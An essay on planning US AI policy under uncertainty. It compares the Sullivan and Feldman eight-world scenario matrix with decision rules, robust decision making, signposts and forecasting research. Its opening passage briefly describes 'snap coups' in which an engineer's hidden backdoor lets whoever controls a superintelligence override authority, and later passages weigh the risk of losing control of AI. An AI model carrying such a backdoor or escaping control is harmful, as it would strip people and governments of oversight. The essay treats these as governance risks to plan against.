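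This matters most when the lead is large. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overrides political and military authority. An engineer could enable one by hiding a backdoor in the system. In World Two, a company could then succeed while American democracy fails. A plan for that world should limit what any executive, official or president can order the system to do.

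Pavel and colleagues conclude that neither states nor companies alone can govern AGI effectively. Their interviewees disagreed about whether a broad partnership between the two was possible. If companies could refuse to take part, much of the advice for Worlds One and Two would be impossible to carry out.

### Other countries and other goals

Countries outside the two leaders appear in the eight worlds mainly as allies, customers or territory to win. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes their position more precisely. An AI middle power has no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate models during development. But its market, regional influence or regulations still give it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what companies must demonstrate about them.

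Such a country might rank the worlds differently. In World Two, it faces one supplier of superintelligence, which can set the price and withdraw access. In World Seven, American and Chinese companies compete to sell it similar systems, so it can bargain. The US government would probably be more comfortable with World Two, while Brazil or Indonesia might prefer World Seven.

Middle powers also need different questions. The paper cites Leicht's argument that their attempts to restrain frontier development through domestic regulation are counterproductive, and that the urge for technological sovereignty leaves them on a "permanent periphery". Whether Leicht is right depends partly on whether the leaders will keep selling to them. A middle power can spend its money on using AI well if sales will continue, but if they might stop, it has reason to pay for its own computing power or a joint project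 with its neighbours, even at a higher price. A Brazilian matrix could replace "Is China racing?" with "Will the leaders keep selling to us?"

Sullivan and Feldman's criteria for success are American and include extending the country's advantages over China. A Chinese planner could accept their description of all eight worlds and still consider World Two among the worst. Someone whose main concern is human survival might prefer a world in which nobody reaches superintelligence, even if American companies earn less.

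Sarma and colleagues point out that two people can accept identical forecasts and still choose differently, because their values, options and tolerance for risk differ. For example, a government official may give more weight to security, and a venture capitalist to innovation. Adding an axis to the matrix would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about what will happen. They need to state their goals separately and judge the policies by each set of goals.

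### How many questions a planner can use

Sullivan and Feldman can fairly reply that a matrix with every important question would be useless. They want the government to have a plan ready for each world. One more yes-or-no question would raise the number of plans from eight to sixteen, and a second would raise it to thirty-two, which is more than a minister could keep in mind during a meeting.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) took completeness much further in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, using 14 questions. Four had four possible answers and ten had three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. They received 42 survey responses on how large an impact each answer would have and 79 on how likely it was. They then combined the answers into 1,120 pairs, used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs by score into four groups, and wrote four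 scenarios from these groups.

The scenarios are readable. In Emergence, for instance, AI advances suddenly in a non-Western country during an arms race, before 2042. But answers with similar scores do not necessarily belong in the same future. The main advantage of a small grid is that a planner can easily change one answer and see what happens to a policy, which is hard to do with these scenarios. The fourteen questions made the survey thorough, but most of that detail is hard to use in the four scenarios.

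The survey is more useful for choosing questions. Respondents gave their highest impact scores to a fast takeoff (88 out of 100), an AI arms race (86) and AI that seeks influence (84). Sullivan and Feldman's axes roughly cover the first two, while the third concerns control.

A limit on the number of axes does not justify choosing these three. Each question should be included only if its answer would change what the planner does. Sarma and colleagues make a related point, that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts often do not show how a decision would affect the outcome. The answer to each question must also be uncertain and largely outside the planner's control, since otherwise it is a known fact or a policy choice.

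| Omitted question | Would the answer change American policy? | How to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the leader control superintelligence? | Yes, it can reverse the advice on pace and access | As an axis in Worlds One to Four |
| Is development centralised? | Yes, but Washington partly decides the answer | As a policy to test in each world |
| Do companies or governments command AI? | Yes, it determines which plans Washington can carry out | As a check on every plan |
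| What happens to other countries? | Sometimes, through alliances and sales | In a separate matrix for each country's own planners |
| Whose goals define success? | Yes, but it does not change what happens in each world | As a separate set of scores |

Only the question of whether anyone can control superintelligence clearly justifies another axis. It also changes the meaning of an existing axis, how hard superintelligence is to copy. If the leader can control superintelligence, the difficulty of copying it protects the leader's advantage. If nobody can control it, that difficulty keeps the number of dangerous projects small, so an agreement between two governments might be enough to stop them all. If nobody can control it and copying is easy, every additional developer adds to the risk of disaster, and Washington needs an agreement that covers far more than China.

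## Testing a policy across the worlds

A government has to choose its policies before it knows which world it is in. Sullivan and Feldman end their essay with a procedure for doing this. Officials first pick a base case and ask whether each major proposal makes sense there. They then look at the worlds that could harm the country most, such as World One, and ask how to prevent or soften the worst outcomes there, however unlikely those worlds seem. Finally, they hedge by adjusting the strategy until it also works in the hardest of the other worlds. At this stage they favour policies that work in several worlds or that they can reverse, and they look for any that would do damage if the base case proved false.

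The National Security Council would run these tests, while the intelligence agencies watched for signs that the odds were changing. The procedure has no rule for how much success in the base case officials should give up for safety in the other worlds. Two officials who want different amounts of protection could therefore follow every step and still disagree.

### Sullivan's own base case

A few months after the essay on the matrix, Sullivan published *The Tech High Ground*, a strategy for competing with China. It does not name a base case or use the matrix, perhaps because it also covers biotechnology and clean energy, but some of its assumptions are visible. Sullivan writes that the contest "has no end date" and that no single moment of triumph will settle it, which is hard to reconcile with World One. He calls being first to a breakthrough a "short-lived prize", which would be true if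 copying were easy. He also says that China has been running a different race from the United States, over production, scale and control of critical inputs. Taken literally, these three statements describe World Eight.

The policies in the article fit World Eight less well. Sullivan argues that tight controls on advanced chips protect one of America's most decisive advantages, and such controls matter most when copying is hard. He is certain that both countries will keep pushing the limits of AI, and warns about loss of control. He recommends more research funding, a long-term industrial policy, strict controls on a short list of technologies and a campaign to sell American systems abroad. These recommendations are closest to the advice for World Five, the long innovation race without superintelligence.

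The article is probably best read as an unstated hedge that leans towards bounded AI. This is defensible, but because Sullivan doesn't name a base case, readers cannot tell what evidence would make him abandon it.

In 2025 Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that working on concrete problems, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and lost jobs, would also leave the government better prepared for an intelligence explosion. If he is right, one policy could serve very different futures. His argument is convincing for cyber defence and technical expertise in government. It is less convincing for the decision whether to mobilise or pause, because practice with job retraining would not help a president much in making it.

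### Four decision rules

A small example shows how the choice of rule can decide the policy. Officials are comparing three options. A frontier sprint puts money, electricity and secrecy behind the most capable systems. A diffusion push puts the same effort into getting American AI into use at home and abroad. A hedge pays for steady frontier research, secure laboratories and new power plants, and sells American systems abroad on condition that buyers do not pass the chips to China. The scores are illustrative and run from 0 to 10, where 10 is best.

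| Policy | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six | Seven | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier sprint | 10 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Diffusion push | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Hedge | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The simplest rule is to choose the policy with the best score in the base case. That policy is the sprint, with 10 points, if the base case is World One, and the diffusion push if it is World Eight.

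An official who wants the highest expected value multiplies each of a policy's scores by the probability of that world and adds up the results. When all eight worlds are equally likely, this sum is the ordinary average. A more cautious official picks the policy whose lowest score is highest.

The fourth rule uses regret, an idea that *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) takes from the statistician L. J. Savage. A policy's regret in a given world is the best score that any of the policies achieves there, minus the policy's own score. In World One the best score is 10, so the hedge has a regret of 10 − 6 = 4 and the diffusion push has a regret of 10 − 1 = 9. An official who follows this rule chooses the policy whose largest regret across the worlds is smallest.

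| Policy | Score in World One | Average with equal weights | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier sprint | 10 | 4.75 | 1 | 9 |
| Diffusion push | 1 | 5.875 | 1 | 9 |
| Hedge | 6 | 5.625 | 5 | 5 |

Each policy is best under at least one rule, so officials could agree on every score and still recommend different policies. The sprint is best if World One is the base case, and the diffusion push has the highest average. The hedge has the best worst-case score and the lowest regret, although it scores no higher than 6 in any world.

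The last two rules can lead to different choices. In World Four all three policies score 5, so there is no regret whichever is chosen. That world therefore doesn't affect the regret rule, but it helps to set the hedge's worst case. Regret counts only the harm from choosing the wrong policy, while the worst-case rule also counts harm that none of the three could have prevented.

Neither rule needs probabilities, which is convenient when experts cannot agree on any, but this also means that a very unlikely world can determine the result. The diffusion push has a regret of 9 only because of World One, and its regret would still be 9 if World One had one chance in a thousand. Lempert and colleagues report several of Savage's other objections to the regret rule, including that an opinion in a group counts as much when one person holds it as when fifty do, and that participants can manipulate the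 result by lying about how much weight they give to different futures.

### How new evidence changes the choice

Equal weights are no more neutral than any other set of probabilities. The linked probabilities from the earlier example give Worlds One and Eight 24 percent each and the other six between 6 and 12 percent. With these probabilities, the diffusion push averages 5.68, the hedge 5.56 and the sprint 4.94. The base-case rule doesn't settle the choice, because the two most likely worlds are tied and have opposite best policies. A planner who broke the tie in favour of World One would choose the sprint, despite a 76 percent chance of being in another world.

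Now suppose officials see evidence that is four times as likely if superintelligence is coming as if it is not. This multiplies their starting odds of 1 to 1 by four, raising the probability of superintelligence from 0.5 to 0.8. If the links between the axes stay the same, the probabilities of Worlds One to Four are each multiplied by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and those of Worlds Five to Eight by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. World One rises from 24 to 38.4 percent, and World Eight falls from 24 to 9.6 percent.

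| Policy | Average before the evidence | Average after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier sprint | 4.94 | 6.56 |
| Diffusion push | 5.68 | 3.98 |
| Hedge | 5.56 | 5.73 |

The sprint goes from last place to first, while the hedge hardly moves. On these scores, the diffusion push has the highest average when the probability of superintelligence is below about 52 percent, the hedge between 52 and 63 percent, and the sprint above that. For officials who start at 50 percent, evidence only 1.7 times as likely with superintelligence as without it would put the sprint ahead.

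The upper threshold depends on how the axes are linked. If superintelligence makes copying easier instead of harder, as in the reversed version of the example, the sprint beats the hedge only once the probability reaches about 72 percent. An official deciding whether to mobilise therefore needs to judge how easy copying will be as well as how fast AI will advance.

Officials can also count the same evidence twice. Two independent findings, each four times as likely under superintelligence, would raise even odds to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If both came from the same company's internal data, the second might add almost nothing, and the correct figure would be much closer to 80 percent. This is a risk because much of the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic.

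### Searching for the conditions under which a policy fails

In robust decision making, a method from the RAND Corporation, analysts start with a promising policy and look for the futures in which it fails, rather than estimating the odds first and then finding the best policy. Lempert and Popper trace the method to the early 1990s, when they were separately studying problems such as climate change and Eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how imperfect computer models could still inform decisions, particularly about future wars.

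The method is meant for what its designers call deep uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how the main forces affect one another, how likely different values of the key variables are, or how to judge the results. AI policy clearly involves all three kinds of uncertainty.

Lempert and colleagues begin by collecting information about the available actions, the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. A computer program combines these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios. People study the results and propose a strategy that seems to do reasonably well in most of them, and the computer searches for scenarios in which that strategy has high regret. People then improve the strategy or suggest surprises the program had not included, and the computer searches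 again.

In the 2003 study, the researchers applied this approach to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They tested fixed near-term strategies, including Stay the Course, Slight Speed-Up and Crash Effort, and found none of them robust. Strategies that set goals and adjust as results come in did better, and the researchers eventually settled on one called Safety Valve. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a safety valve as a mechanism that keeps emissions reductions going but stops them from becoming too expensive. The researchers then looked for the futures in which Safety Valve did worst. They intended the study as a demonstration rather than as advice, and RAND experts stood in for the public and the interest groups.

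Lempert, Groves and colleagues (2006), in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, grouped the futures in which a strategy fails and turned each group into a scenario that people can read and discuss. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, applied this to California's water supply, using statistics on many simulation runs to find the scenarios that mattered most to the decision. Sullivan and Feldman instead choose the matrix's axes first and the policies afterwards. A matrix is much quicker to make, but its axes may not be the ones on which a given policy depends.

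The earlier example about chip controls shows what such a search can find. Halving a rival's supply of foreign chips delayed a training run by seven and a half months if every chip was foreign, but by less than two weeks if only a tenth were. If officials think the controls are worthwhile only when they delay the run by at least three months, the controls fail once the rival makes more than about 43 percent of its chips at home. Officials can then track that percentage instead of relying on the label "easy or hard to catch up".

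Analysts can also search the three-policy example for how much the probability of superintelligence can change before a policy scores far below the best one. The table uses average scores and holds the links between the axes fixed.

| Policy | Within one point of the best | Within two points of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier sprint | 48 to 100 percent | 39 to 100 percent |
| Diffusion push | 0 to 66 percent | 0 to 75 percent |
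| Hedge | 36 to 83 percent | 20 to 100 percent |

Lempert and colleagues define a robust strategy as one that performs "reasonably well" compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures. Somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and that decision can change which policy is most robust. If officials will accept a shortfall of only one point, the diffusion push meets that standard over the widest range of probabilities, but the hedge does if they will accept two.

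Robustness also suits some decision-makers better than others. Lempert and colleagues note that an entrepreneur seeking great wealth, or a leader who wants to overturn the existing order, may care more about the few futures that offer huge gains. A government that believes it is losing the AI race might reason the same way and choose to sprint even if the odds are poor. American officials could be badly wrong if they expect Beijing to hedge because they would.

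For AI, the relationships are the hardest part. Water engineers can model how rainfall and demand affect a reservoir, but nobody has a comparable model of how an American crash programme would change Chinese spending, or of how much faster a laboratory would work with twice the chips. The eight-world table avoids the problem by using a person's judgment in each cell. Varying these judgments thousands of times on a computer would show which ones affect the results, but it would not show whether the judgments are right.

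### Signposts and triggers

Planners can adapt a policy well only if they can tell when to change it. Lempert and colleagues describe an earlier RAND method, Assumption-Based Planning, which divides a plan into three parts. Shaping actions are meant to bring about a good future, hedging actions limit the damage from a bad one, and signposts are observations that planners treat as warnings to change the mix of actions. A good signpost differs between worlds, and officials can see it in time to act.

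Sullivan and Feldman suggest tracking the pace of progress at the frontier, the speed at which others reproduce new capabilities, and shifts in Chinese investment. For the first axis, Sarma and colleagues add a second test to their threshold of half of AI research being automated. Planners should also rethink longer timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. One or two signposts for each axis are enough to start with:

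| Axis | Signpost | Change to watch for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Share of AI research that AI substantially automates | Above half: superintelligence more likely | Companies hold the data |
| AI progress | Length of software project that AI completes alone | Several weeks: superintelligence more likely | Says little about research judgment |
| Catching up | Time until a Chinese company matches a new frontier model and can serve as many users | Shorter: catching up is easier | Both sides have unreleased models |
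| Catching up | Share of China's AI chips made in China | Higher: chip controls matter less | Smuggling hides the total |
| China's strategy | Chips and electricity that Beijing moves from deployment to frontier training | More: China is racing | A secret programme would not show up |

The half-of-research test is inexact because half of the tasks, half of the working hours and half of the important decisions are different things. Sarma and colleagues also note that more automation need not mean faster progress, because maintaining the existing pace may take more and more automation. Officials should therefore consider the share of automated research alongside a measure of how fast models are improving. If both rise, the evidence for the superintelligence scenario is much stronger.

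Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessment but warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They argue that AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks designed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define beforehand, people dispute what they mean once AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances.

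The same history could support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps policy stayed the same because nobody had committed to doing anything when AI reached those milestones. A compromise would make the review automatic but not the response. When AI crossed a threshold, named officials would have to meet within a few weeks, compare the existing policy with the alternatives and publish a decision, even if they decided to change nothing.

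How early officials should act depends on the kind of policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a problem even before it is sold. They would fund research and training continuously, because starting and stopping is expensive. Help for displaced workers can wait until AI affects jobs and wages, but a government has to build the system for delivering it years earlier.

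### Who can see the evidence

The most informative signs of rapid progress are inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues list internal measures of productivity, records of who or what wrote each piece of code, and the number of experiments that AI agents run. METR saw such data at Anthropic but could not publish much of it.

Companies also have reasons to distort what they report, which makes their announcements weaker evidence. A laboratory that is raising money may exaggerate how much research its AI does, while one that fears regulation may understate it. Suppose the probability that a company announces that AI does half of its research is 0.8 if superintelligence is coming and 0.6 if it is not. The announcement is only 1.33 times as likely under superintelligence, so it raises officials' probability of superintelligence from 50 to 57 percent. On the illustrative scores, that is just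 enough to favour the hedge, whereas an independent finding four times as likely under superintelligence would have favoured the sprint.

Sarma and colleagues propose that laboratories measure automation in a common format, so that they could later share the results with regulators or trusted evaluators. They acknowledge that no company wants to go first, because going first might reveal something useful to competitors or invite regulation. Industry commitments or agreements arranged by the government could help. An evaluator with full access could also report only whether a company had crossed an agreed threshold, which would reveal much less than the underlying data. The US government would still have to trust the evaluator, and people outside government could not check the judgment.

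No such evaluator has comparable access to Chinese laboratories, so the evidence on the third axis will remain worse than the evidence on the first. American officials may learn that their own companies are moving faster well before they learn whether China has responded. They could therefore sprint while China is still waiting.

Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they would rather combine many imperfect indicators and update them continuously. They also concede that on the shortest timelines, the most important decisions may have to be made before the evidence is available.

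### The cost of switching late

A signpost is useful only if officials can act on it. For example, a signpost might appear with probability 0.8 if superintelligence is coming and 0.2 if it is not. If it appears, the probability of superintelligence rises to 80 percent and officials choose the sprint, which then averages 6.56. If it does not appear, the probability falls to 20 percent and they choose the diffusion push, which averages 7.38. The signpost is as likely to appear as not, so a government that can wait and then switch without any loss averages 6.97. Without the signpost, its best average is 5.68.

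In practice, switching policies is slow because power plants, laboratories and security clearances take years, and the rival keeps advancing. In the table below, the government has to pick a policy before it sees the signpost, and it gets only part of the gain if it changes course afterwards.

| Starting policy | Share of the gain kept after switching | Average if the signpost appears | Average if it does not | Overall |
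|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion push | Half | 5.27 | 7.38 | 6.33 |
| Diffusion push | A quarter | 4.62 | 7.38 | 6.00 |
| Hedge | Half | 6.14 | 6.39 | 6.27 |

If switching is equally easy from the hedge and the diffusion push, starting with the diffusion push is slightly better. The hedge is better once a late move from the diffusion push to the sprint keeps less than about 45 percent of its gain. The case for the hedge therefore depends on whether it shortens the later switch. Spare electricity and secure data centres do that, but giving every agency a little more money doesn't.

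Political delay may be longer than technical delay. Sullivan said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* that Congress generally acts on complex subjects only after an event such as a catastrophe on the scale of 9/11 or a wave of job losses. He therefore wants the government to prepare rules and tools in advance and decide later when to use them. Congress would probably write better emergency powers if it debated them calmly in 2027 than if it passed them in a week in 2029.

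Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues say the usual argument for acting as if AGI were near is that being unprepared would be disastrous, while early investment in talent and testing would be useful anyway. But they warn that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending. Poor regulation can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research whose absence nobody will ever notice. They conclude that governments should start with policies that are useful on any timeline, and say openly which others depend on a particular timeline.

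They also suggest that plans for demanding scenarios often work well in easier ones. This is true of some preparations, such as better cyber defence, but not of whole strategies. In the example, the sprint is the best policy for World One and by far the worst for World Eight.

### What officials can reverse

A law is easier to reverse than its effects. Washington can quickly tighten chip export controls, but it cannot get back chips already sold. If it lifts a ban, customers who have moved to Chinese suppliers may stay with them. Nobody can recall published model weights. When the evidence is unclear, officials should consider which mistake would be easier to correct. A company that keeps a model private for six more months loses some users, but it can still publish the model afterwards.

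The same reasoning applies to a sprint. Congress can cancel the funding, but by then China may have started its own programme in response, and Chinese leaders would have little reason to stop just because the Americans had. Damage to alliances also lasts.

However, officials should not make everything reversible. Lempert and colleagues note that good strategies usually close off some options, and that appearing inflexible can win concessions. They cite the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who plainly cannot swerve has an advantage, but two such drivers will crash.

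An agreement with China has a milder form of the same problem. If either government could leave freely, neither would dare to slow down. Inspections, public commitments and penalties for leaving might make the agreement work because they make it harder to reverse. Allies also want lasting commitments, because the flexibility that helps American planners is a risk for everyone who depends on them. A country that runs its hospitals on American AI needs to know that Washington will not withdraw access when American planners change their base case.

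### What the scores hide

A single score can decide which policy wins in this example. With the linked probabilities, the diffusion push leads the hedge by 0.12 points. If one official scored the hedge 6 instead of 5 in World Eight, the hedge's average would rise by 0.24 and it would win. A group should find the cells that could change the result and debate those before debating the averages.

Unless the planner weights the worlds by their stakes, the scale also assumes that a point is worth the same in every world. But World One might determine the balance of power for generations, while World Eight might only affect who sells the most software. If each point in World One counts double, the linked averages become 7.34 for the sprint, 7.00 for the hedge and 5.92 for the diffusion push. If it counts more than 2.25 times as much, the sprint also has the lowest maximum regret.

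A policy can also change how likely each world is. Suppose an American sprint would make China race in every case. All the probability in the even-numbered worlds would then move to the odd-numbered ones, raising the sprint's average score from 4.94 to 5.60. The sprint seems better because it has caused the race in which it is most useful. This happens when officials give it 10 points in World One for being the best response to a dangerous situation. They should instead score how well things would turn out for people, and estimate separate probabilities for each policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind, meaning forecasts of how a projected path would change under different strategies.

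Averages are most misleading when a loss is permanent. In the example, after the evidence for superintelligence, the sprint leads the hedge by 6.56 to 5.73. Suppose that in Worlds One to Four the sprint also carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of AI, which the hedge avoids. The hedge then has the higher average if losing control scores below about −3. A scale that stops at 0 can't include such a score. Most people would consider losing control of AI much worse, compared with losing an export market, than a score of −3 suggests.

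Before calculating any averages, officials could set a limit on the chance of a permanent disaster and reject every policy that exceeds it. But holding back might also exceed the limit, if it let a reckless rival reach superintelligence first. If every policy exceeds the limit, officials have to compare the disasters themselves and decide how much they can still reduce each risk.

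## Whether scenario exercises improve judgment and planning

A test of policies across eight worlds depends on the judgments people put into the table. A scenario exercise may make those judgments better or worse, but few researchers have checked. Frith and Tapinos (2020) write in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely offers robust evidence.

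The best-known success is still Wack's warning to Shell before the oil shock of 1973. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) argue in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* that such anecdotes cannot show that a method works in general. Nobody knows what Shell would have done without the scenarios, and companies seldom publicise exercises that produced nothing useful.

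### What planners do with the axes

In theory, the axes help people with different views of the future to think within one structure. *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique* (van 't Klooster and van Asselt, 2006) draws on two years of observing professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. It describes three coexisting uses of the axes, as a backbone, a building scaffold and a foundation. Because a scaffold is removed after construction but a foundation has to stay, colleagues could agree on two axes and still disagree about whether the final scenarios had to follow them.

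Ramirez and Wilkinson, in *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, describe a similar split among planners within the same school. Some treat the matrix as a grid and others as a set of frames. If Sullivan and Feldman's matrix is a grid, the real world can lie anywhere between the poles and drift from World Five towards World One. If the eight worlds are frames, each is a separate way of looking at the whole situation, with nothing in between. Sullivan and Feldman seem to want both, since they number the worlds but also let planners treat each axis as a spectrum.

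Officials can mean different things when they assign percentages to scenarios. One might write "World One, 30 percent" to mean that this future has a 30 percent chance of happening, while another might mean that the present is 30 percent of the way there, so averaging their answers would make no sense.

Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024), in *N-Factorial Scenarios*, object to using sliding scales as axes. They want each axis to offer two answers that exclude each other and together cover every possibility. One published matrix on digital technology fails this test because it contrasts "proactive" public policy with "laissez-faire", although governments have other choices. Treating each of the matrix's four poles as a separate yes-or-no question gives 16 combinations instead of the original four.

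"Racing" and "not racing" pass the test, but "superintelligence" and "bounded and jagged" do not, because some cases fit neither pole. Neither the Dutch observations nor these two critiques measured whether anyone made bad decisions as a result.

### Why detailed futures seem more likely

Psychologists have found a more serious problem, the unpacking effect. When people estimate the probability of each part of an event separately, their estimates usually add up to more than their estimate for the whole event. A leading explanation, support theory, is that people judge how likely something is by how much evidence for it comes to mind, and a specific description brings more to mind than a general one.

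*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes two experiments in which some students estimated the chance of a terrorist attack. Others estimated both the chance of an attack by Al Qaeda and the chance of an attack by people with no link to it. Every attack is one or the other, so the two answers should have added up to roughly the first group's estimate, but their sum was 2.4 times as large.

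A scenario exercise deliberately breaks the future down into separate possibilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how doing this affects political experts' judgment, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, the book's main study ran for almost 20 years and found that experts did barely better than someone who gave each of three outcomes the same chance. "Foxes", who combine many ideas and change their minds fairly readily, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent.

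The scenario experiments reversed this ranking. Tetlock had experts imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's futures added up to 158 percent, according to a summary by Econlib (2006), an economics website. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that never happened. Foxes who specialised in the country made the largest errors, while hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd ideas protected them.

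Probabilities that total 158 percent are wrong whatever happened to Canada. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence because it comes from only two topics, and it depends partly on Canada staying together. If Quebec had seceded, the experts who had imagined it most vividly would have looked wise. Still, the result should worry anyone planning an exercise on AI, since open-minded specialists are the people a government would invite.

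### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues looked for the same error in fifty British intelligence analysts. Each read about a detainee from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. The analysts learned how common 12 traits were in each tribe and which ones the detainee had. They then estimated the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe.

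Half of the analysts had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard intelligence technique, and had to use it, while the other half could work however they liked. The technique resembles a scenario matrix in that analysts fill in a table, with possible explanations along the top and evidence down the side.

The four probabilities should have added up to 1. On average they added up to 1.77 for analysts who used the technique and 1.54 for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysts also gave probabilities that the detainee was friendly or hostile, which grouped the four tribes into two pairs. Those two probabilities added up to 0.95 and 0.98 for the two groups of analysts, so both groups were much more consistent with two options than with four.

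The researchers then corrected the answers by replacing each analyst's four numbers with the closest set that adds up to 1. For example, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 became 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. This cut the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the corrected answers of all fifty analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent, and groups of three achieved most of the gain from averaging.

The 61 percent sounds more impressive than it is. Mandel and colleagues warn that averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by about as much, because it pulls everything towards 25 percent. The correct answers were 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent, so it is easy to work out how two lazy strategies would have done:

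| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Analysts' own answers | 0.23 |
| Each analyst's answers, corrected to add up to 1 | 0.15 |
| 25 percent for every tribe | 0.13 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.10 |
| Corrected answers, averaged across fifty analysts | 0.09 |

An analyst who ignored all the evidence and copied the population figures would have been nearly as accurate as the corrected average of fifty colleagues. Averaging did put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it could not do with random answers. These analysts had only 14 months of experience on average and solved a single artificial puzzle, so more experienced people might do better. But the puzzle was easier than their normal work, because all the evidence was accurate and came with exact numbers.

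### Putting odds on eight worlds

Officials who put odds on Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds can make the same mistake, with twice as many options. Suppose a group gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance when asked directly. It then spends a day discussing the worlds, mostly the dramatic ones, and gives Worlds One to Four a total of 80 percent and Worlds Five to Eight a total of 50, which adds up to 130 percent.

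Dividing each probability by the total of 130 percent makes them add up to 100 again, but it leaves superintelligence at about 62 percent. In the earlier three-policy example, that would move the officials from the diffusion push to the hedge, and almost to the sprint, even though they had learned nothing new about AI. Rescaling removes an exaggeration only if people have exaggerated every world by the same proportion.

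A better method is to ask questions with only two possible answers, since the analysts' totals for such questions were nearly right. The eight worlds need seven of these questions. One is about superintelligence, two are about catching up (with and without superintelligence), and four are about China, one for each combination of earlier answers. Multiplying the probabilities of the answers that lead to each world gives eight probabilities that always add up to 100 percent. Yes-or-no questions can pull estimates towards 50 percent, so officials should also estimate the probability of each world directly and look for large differences. If Worlds One to Four add up to far more than the group's direct estimate for superintelligence, its members should check whether they have found a new reason to expect it or have only been swayed by a better story.

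Several officials should also write down their odds separately before anyone averages them. AI has no equivalent of the population shares that would have helped the analysts so much, because no country has built a superintelligence.

### What forecasting tournaments found

The most favourable evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began sponsoring in 2011. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then forecast events such as whether Italy's Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

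Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and question assumptions. It also warned them not to overpredict change or give a full set of outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Probability training taught people to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not.

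Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that scenario training beat no training in the first year, and that probability training beat both. Their average scores, for questions that stayed open at least a month, suggest when each kind of training helped:

| Forecasters | When they forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
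|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | First week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Individuals | Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Individuals | Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Teams | First week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Teams | Middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Teams | Last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters had the least news. By the middle of a question's forecasting period, it no longer gave an advantage, but probability training still did. These averages do not adjust for which questions people chose to answer, so small differences mean little. If the pattern is real, it is mildly encouraging for AI planners, because most of their evidence has yet to arrive.

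Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed the same first year in *Developing expert political judgment* and found no difference between the two courses. Scenario training improved scores by 11 percent and probability training by 10 percent. They compared 384 people who had each forecast more than 30 questions, whereas Mellers and colleagues started with 1,593 and included people working in teams. The different samples may explain the disagreement. The researchers merged the two courses in the second year, so the tournaments never tested scenario training on its own again.

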